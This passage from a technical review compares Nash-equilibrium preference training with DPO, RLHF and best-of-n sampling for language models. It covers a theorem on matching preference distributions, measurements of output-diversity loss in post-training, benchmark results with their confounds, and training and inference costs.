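Let π* be a target policy that gives every response a nonzero probability. If the first player's response y differs from the second player's response y', the first player receives f(π*(y) / π*(y')), and if they are the same, the first player receives a constant C. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the ratio is the odds that people prefer y to y', so this covers every smooth function of the preference probability. Both f and C must be the same for every target and every number of responses n, because developers know neither the exact target probabilities nor n. The theorem shows that no such payoff makes π* the only equilibrium for every target.

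To see why, note that if π* is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every response y':

Σ π*(y) f(π*(y) / π*(y')) + C π*(y'), summing over y ≠ y', is the same for every y'.

The equality has to survive a small shift of probability between two other responses. Working through the derivatives shows that f must have the form

f(x) = a log x + b + c/x.

Substituting this into the sum leaves two terms that depend on y': −a log π*(y') and (C − b + c(n − 1)) π*(y'). Both terms vanish for every target only if a = 0 and C = b − c(n − 1). None of these constants may depend on n, so c must also be zero. The payoff is then constant, so every policy is an equilibrium.

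If the payoff could depend on n, the number of possible responses, matching would be possible. One solution sets f(x) = −1/x and C = n − 1. With two responses and a 51% majority, the first player gains one point for copying the opponent's response and loses about one point for differing from it. The opponent has the opposite incentive, so both players vary their responses, as in matching pennies. For a language model, n is extremely large and unknown.

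The theorem doesn't rule out adding a regulariser to the game, which Liu and colleagues suggest as future work. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the matching policy is the equilibrium of a game in which the payoff is the log-odds of preference and each player receives an entropy bonus of weight one. But the log-odds are then a difference of two scores, so the game splits into two separate copies of the problem that Xiao and colleagues solved, and the competition between players plays no part in producing the match.

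### Several answers for each user

Varied outputs satisfy fewer users when each user sees only one answer. If 80% of people prefer y₁ and the rest prefer y₂, a model that always gives y₁ satisfies 80% of users, while one that gives y₁ 80% of the time and y₂ 20% of the time satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Variety can help when users see several answers and pick one.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that draws k responses and lets the user choose the best. An opponent offers a single response, and the model wins if the user likes at least one of the model's k responses as much as the opponent's. Cai and Zheng prove that, for every population, there is a policy whose k independent samples win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any opponent. Two samples can therefore guarantee a win rate of about 67%, and nine can guarantee 90%.

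The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each give one response. A player wins only if the user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others. At most one player can win, so when all players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another response, so no response beats all k samples from the equilibrium policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

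No method can guarantee more than a k/(k + 1) chance that a person will like one of the model's k answers at least as much as any given alternative. Suppose all rankings are equally common and there are a great many possible responses. Then there is some response that the model almost always leaves out, and when it does, a randomly chosen person prefers that response to all k answers with probability 1/(k + 1).

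Repeated samples from a Nash policy can do much worse. When 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, every sample is y₁, and the other 49% still prefer y₂ however many samples they see. The win rate against y₂ therefore stays at 51% for any number of samples k. Cai and Zheng use this construction to prove that Nash training, though optimal when the user sees one answer, cannot guarantee a win rate more than slightly above one half.

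In the game with k + 1 players, by contrast, a player who duplicates someone else's response cannot win, so each player has a reason to offer responses the others leave out. With an 80% majority and k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives y₁ two-thirds of the time. Two samples from this policy win 91% of the time against either response, whereas two from the Nash policy win only 80% against y₂.

The treatment of duplicates matters more than Cai and Zheng acknowledge. Their written definition of the Nash policy counts identical responses as a win for the first player. Under that rule, if a 51% majority prefers one of two responses, the two-player solution would be mixed, giving the preferred response 51% of the time and the other 49%. Their negative result holds under the usual rule, which counts a response compared with itself as one half.

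In the twenty-annotator example, the lowest win rates against any single response are as follows.

| Policy | Two answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 45% | 45% |
| Nash policy (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | 71% | 87% |
| Reference policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 80% | 95.2% |
| Best policy for that number of answers | 82% | 95.5% |
| Guarantee for any population, k/(k + 1) | 67% | 83% |

Here the Nash policy benefits from extra samples because it is mixed, but it rarely gives A, which 30% of annotators rank first. The untrained reference policy does better than the Nash policy and nearly as well as the best policy. That would not happen with realistic text because, as Cai and Zheng point out, uniform sampling needs roughly as many answers as there are possible responses.

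Training such a policy is an open problem. For more than two players, no general result guarantees that self-play will converge, but Cai and Zheng show that if a simple gradient method converges, it reaches an equilibrium. The best policy also depends on k, so developers must decide in advance how many answers to offer. They also need users to read every answer, or a second model that can predict which one each user would choose.

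### Measured variety

The theory describes fully trained policies, but real training stops earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt from seven-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks. To measure diversity of meaning, they converted each answer into an embedding and averaged the distances between the embeddings.

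The table shows how much diversity changed at each stage, in percentage points of the original model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, trains the model to imitate example answers. The Think models learned from long chains of reasoning written by two other models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader mixture of sources.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
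|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss of diversity happened before any preference training. DPO removed far more diversity from the Instruct models than from the Think models, which had little left by then. The choice of preference algorithm therefore explains only part of the loss. Instruct training complicates the comparison because it started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the diversity that model had lost.

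Reinforcement learning changed the totals by five points or less, even though this stage rewarded checkable answers and had no KL penalty. Models that went straight from the original checkpoint to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity. Removing the penalty evidently doesn't cause immediate collapse, although the penalty would prevent collapse in the limit. But the models that went straight to reinforcement learning improved less on some tasks. In creative writing they beat the original model only about half the time, whereas the finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons.

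On creative writing, the Think models' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct words and phrases would have shown an increase in diversity.

Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because a better model makes fewer distinct mistakes. To check this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming less varied. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained.

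Questions of opinion are closest to the concerns of Xiao and colleagues. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, the Think models lost 78% of their diversity of meaning, but their answers contradicted one another more often than they agreed, by a separate measure of logical consistency. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or incoherence. Neither measure tests preference matching, because neither compares the models' answers with how opinion is divided among people.

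Smaller experiments also find that DPO's outputs are relatively uniform. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO with two losses that omit its log-ratio reward, using 25 responses to each prompt from Anthropic's dialogue data. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses overlap in wording, was 0.93 for DPO and 0.90 and 0.88 for the alternatives. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.29 for DPO, against 0.35 and 0.33. On 100 prompts from UltraFeedback, *TokenRatio* (2026) reports lower entropy and more overlap for DPO and similar methods, but describes the effect as mild.

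Several methods try to preserve more variety. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours preferred responses that are also unusual, and some versions of DPO that treat nearly equal responses as ties instead of forcing a choice. Soft preference learning weights the entropy and reference terms of the KL penalty separately, so developers can encourage more variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point.

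The results for soft preference learning are mixed. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. RLHF reduced diversity in most settings, and soft preference learning usually preserved more of it than RLHF did. But with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, soft preference learning produced the least diverse outputs of any method tested. With two of the models, its answers were also worse than those of the untrained model.

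In the comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, 16 answers from the finished models on school mathematics problems were about as varied as 1.3 completely different ones. This matters for methods that choose among samples, because selection can do little when the samples are all alike. The comparison did not cover Nash training or best-of-n sampling.

No one appears to have measured output diversity for Nash-RS. Measuring it in the experiment by Liu and colleagues would not have tested their theorem about mixed policies, because that experiment used Bradley–Terry preferences.

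## Measured performance and cost

In most published experiments, Nash training scores higher than DPO. On AlpacaEval, which most of them use, the lead ranges from about two to fourteen percentage points. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers ran DPO. In the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, drawing fresh responses during training improved DPO by 30 points. A fair test therefore gives both methods fresh responses and the same starting model, prompts and source of preferences.

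### Five experiments with DPO as the baseline

The oldest examples, SPPO and INPO, date from 2024. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) tests MNPO with earlier versions of the model as opponents. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares INPO with XPO, a form of online DPO that encourages exploration. It also tests its own extension of INPO, DENPO, which trains an adversary to find responses that the data cover poorly. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements DNO from its published description.

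All five experiments ran for three rounds, and at least four took their prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Nash method | Starting model | Source of preferences | Judge | Before training | DPO | Nash method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 17.1% | 22.3% and 26.4% (two iterative versions) | 28.5% |
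| INPO | Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | Eight-billion-parameter preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0% | 28.5% (iterative) | 42.6% |
| DNO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o ratings | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 37.0% (offline) | 45.3% |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | ArmoRM, a reward model | GPT-5-mini | 50.2% | 54.4% (probably offline) | 57.3% |
| INPO and DENPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Skywork reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.6% | 40.8% (XPO) | 45.8% and 47.9% |

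Scores in different rows are not comparable. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9% in tests by Wu and colleagues, but 28.6% with one judge and 34.8% with another in tests by Nan and colleagues. Small differences within a row may be due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of an unadjusted win rate is close to two points, and the SPPO, DNO and original INPO results come from a single reported training run per model.

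### What the gains come from

DNO's eight-point lead over offline DPO is weak evidence about Nash training, because the practical version of DNO uses the DPO loss and differs in its data. In each round, the model generates five new responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o rates them alongside its own answer. When Tsai and colleagues left out GPT-4o's answers, the score fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO. (The 43.9% comes from a separate run of the full method.) The two 37% models had different data and training budgets, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but GPT-4o's answers clearly contributed much of the gain.

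The comparison with DPO in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO) has a similar problem. The paper lists DPO among the offline methods, so its DPO baseline probably trained on stored responses while INPO and MNPO generated new ones. The main experiment also took its preferences from a single reward model, which can't produce non-transitive preferences, although the paper suggests that MNPO's results come from accommodating diverse and non-transitive preferences.

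Fresh samples also help models that generate images. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points. A Nash-style method scored higher than both on all five.

The SPPO experiment is better matched. Wu and colleagues ran iterative versions of DPO and IPO with the same starting model, prompts and preference model as SPPO. In each round, all three methods generated five responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst of them. After three rounds, SPPO scored 28.5%, DPO 22.3% and IPO 20.1%. But an earlier Snorkel AI model, trained by iterative DPO with the same starting model, prompts and preference model, scored 26.4%. The two DPO models differ by 4.1 points, about twice SPPO's 2.1-point lead over the Snorkel AI model.

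Wu and colleagues also tested whether SPPO benefits from comparing each response with several opponents. Estimating win rates from all five responses gave 28.5%, and estimating them from only the best and worst gave 28.3%. Choosing the best and worst still required comparing all five, so the second method would not have saved any comparisons.

The original INPO experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the training method from the effect of the preference source. It ran INPO and iterative DPO, each once with a Bradley–Terry reward model and once with a preference model, drawing eight responses per prompt each time.

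| | AlpacaEval, reward model | AlpacaEval, preference model | Arena-Hard, reward model | Arena-Hard, preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% | 37.8% |

INPO led DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval even with the reward model, so most of its advantage must come from something other than handling cyclic preferences. Switching to the preference model helped INPO more than DPO on AlpacaEval but helped DPO more on Arena-Hard, so there is no consistent sign that INPO makes better use of general preferences.

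Nan and colleagues provide independent support for INPO, which beat XPO by an average of five points over three training runs with the same reward model, prompts and number of rounds. The standard deviation between runs was only about half a point for each method. The sampling differed, however, because XPO drew half of its responses from the starting model and INPO drew all of its responses from the current one. Here too, a reward model supplied the preferences, so preference cycles can't explain INPO's lead.

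The loss may explain part of it, since INPO's loss, like IPO's, targets a fixed gap between log-ratios and DPO's doesn't. But it can't explain all of it. Removing the pull towards the original reference policy turns INPO's loss into the IPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference. This version still scored 41.6% in the original experiment, yet iterative IPO did worse than iterative DPO in the SPPO experiment, which suggests that the settings and the preference model matter at least as much as the loss.

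Tuning can outweigh the choice of method. Nan and colleagues tried INPO with four step sizes, and its score ranged from 45.8% down to 26.8%, which is below the untrained model's score. Tsai and colleagues found that a tenfold change in learning rate moved win rates by 5 to 10 points. A fair comparison needs equal tuning effort for both methods, but in the original INPO experiment, the researchers searched over five step sizes for INPO and ran iterative DPO according to an existing recipe.

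### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling as baselines

Fewer experiments compare Nash training with reward-based reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF-trained model in summarisation tests by Munos and colleagues.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) found a similar margin in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on HelpSteer2 prompts for 1,000 steps. Nash-MD won 60.7% of comparisons with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that works like PPO but has no value network. The leader in their method, SLHF, tied with Nash-MD. The follower, which revises the leader's answer, beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time.

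Unlike most of the experiments above, this one used a preference model whose judgements contained cycles. But the same model also judged the results, as in the Nash-RS experiment. Pásztor and colleagues tried 45 combinations of settings for Nash-MD and only nine for RLOO, because Nash-MD has an extra mixture parameter to tune.

Best-of-n sampling is a strong baseline when training gains are small. Wu and colleagues used PairRM to choose among 16 responses from the original Mistral model, which raised its score from 17.1% to 22.5%. That is slightly above their iterative DPO model after three rounds, but six points below SPPO. Choosing among 16 responses from the SPPO model gave the highest score, 32.1%, so selection still helped after three rounds of training with the same preference model.

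### Judges, answer length and untested cycles

A model can learn the biases of the preference model used to train it, so a judge with similar biases will overstate the improvement. Wu and colleagues used both PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo to judge their models. PairRM rated the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, while GPT-4 Turbo ranked IPO last of the three methods. They attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long answers, since the average IPO answer had grown from 1,676 to 2,760 characters.

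The overlap between training and evaluation is greatest in the DNO experiment, where GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, supplied the opponent's answers and judged the results. Tsai and colleagues cite measurements of how much a judge favours models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The average score for this bias was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3–9% when the two models belonged to the same family. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the trained model kept 62% of its gain. The loss could reflect either worse ratings or less similarity to the judge.

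Answer length can distort win rates even when the judge is independent. DNO increased Mistral-7B's average answer length from 1,375 characters to 7,506. AlpacaEval adjusts for length statistically, but the adjustment can decide which method wins. Pásztor and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with SLHF and compared its leader with a DPO model that started from the same checkpoint. The leader scored 35.0% and the DPO model 33.4% with the adjustment, but 25.6% and 40.2% without it. They describe SLHF's win rates as substantially higher, which is true of the follower's adjusted score (44.6%) but not of the leader's. The training data also differed, because the DPO model had learned from responses written by more capable models.

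The benchmark can be manipulated. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a program that gave the same specially crafted answer to every prompt reached an adjusted win rate of 86.5%.

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and the evaluation of Best-of-Nash all use fixed opponents, so they don't test the property that defines a Nash policy. A direct test would use preferences that contain cycles, search for the strongest opponent of each trained model, and measure how often that opponent wins. This could show whether Nash training has a benefit that current benchmarks miss.

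### What each method costs

The next table gives the approximate computation needed for each training prompt and each user request. The sample sizes come from the experiments where possible. A score is for one response, and a comparison is between two.

| Method | Models involved in training | New responses per prompt | Scores or comparisons per prompt | Work per user request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
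| Offline DPO | Policy, reference | None | None | 1 response |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value network | 1 | 1 score | 1 response |
| Iterative DPO, 8 samples | Policy, reference, reward model | 8 | 8 scores | 1 response |
| Nash-MD | Policy, reference, preference model | 2 | 1 comparison | 1 response |
| SPPO, 5 samples | Policy, previous policy, preference model | 5 | 10 comparisons | 1 response |
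| INPO, 8 samples | Policy, previous policy, reference, preference model | 8 | 11 comparisons | 1 response |
| Nash-RS (correct rule), τ = 0.1, B₁ = B₂ = 8 | Policy, reference, value network, preference model | About 1,200 | About 9,700 comparisons | 1 response |
| SLHF | Policy, reference, preference model | 2 | 1 comparison | 1 response, or 2 with the follower |
| Best-of-16 | None, given a reward model | None | None | 16 responses, 16 scores |
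| Best-of-Nash, 64 samples | None, given a preference model | None | None | 64 responses, 2,016 comparisons |

Using more models doesn't always require more memory. PPO needs all four of its models throughout training, although developers can spread them across machines. SPPO, INPO and iterative DPO work in rounds, so developers can label each round's responses and unload the preference model before training. As with DPO, they can compute the older models' probabilities in advance, which keeps peak memory low. SLHF saves memory by using one model, with different prompts, as both leader and follower.

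Comparing responses in pairs takes more computation than scoring them individually because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing all 28 pairs of eight responses means reading 56 responses, seven times as many as scoring requires. With 64 responses, comparison requires 63 times as many readings. Win rates also have to be estimated again when the model's opponent changes, while scores remain valid.

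INPO avoids most of these comparisons with a knockout tournament. Four matches split the eight responses into winners and losers, and six more find the best winner and the worst loser. A final match checks that the best winner beats the worst loser. Nash-MD needs only one comparison per prompt, but it generates the opponent's response from a blend of two models, so both models have to run for every token.

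A method may also need many samples before the model generates useful responses. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which the model almost never generates them, so INPO fails to improve until the number of samples is exponential in 1/τ. Online DPO has the same weakness. DENPO's search for informative opponents is meant to reduce it, but requires training an adversary alongside the model.

Whether best-of-n sampling uses less processor time than training depends on how many requests the model will answer. The DNO experiment allows a rough estimate. In each round, four A100 graphics processors took three to four hours to generate about 107,000 responses and another six to eight hours to train the model. Three rounds took about as much processor time as generating 960,000 responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per request, so it would use the same amount after about 64,000 requests.

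That estimate leaves out the cost of scoring responses, trying different settings and making the experiment's 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. Including the settings trials and the GPT-4o calls would make training more expensive, so it would take more requests to break even. A popular chatbot would still reach that number quickly. Best-of-n sampling is cheaper for a company that needs a few thousand good answers once, or that can't change the model's weights.

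Delay matters as well as total compute. Best-of-n sampling can generate its responses in parallel, but SLHF's follower can't start until the leader has finished.

### What developers report using

The training recipes published in 2025 use simpler methods. Olmo 3's developers followed DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek trained R1 using both reinforcement learning with GRPO and fine-tuning on filtered responses. Meta described training Llama 4 with supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then DPO. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind reported using an improved version of BOND, which trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling.

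No Nash method appears in these recipes, even though researchers at Google DeepMind developed Nash-MD and Online-IPO. A lack of software is unlikely to be the main reason, since Pásztor and colleagues chose Nash-MD as a baseline partly because it has a well-tested open-source implementation. Companies that keep their recipes private may use Nash training.

The move towards checkable rewards also reduces the need for Nash methods. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, every right answer beats every wrong one, so preferences can't form a cycle. Nash training could still be useful for requests with no checkable answer, where people disagree about what makes a response good.
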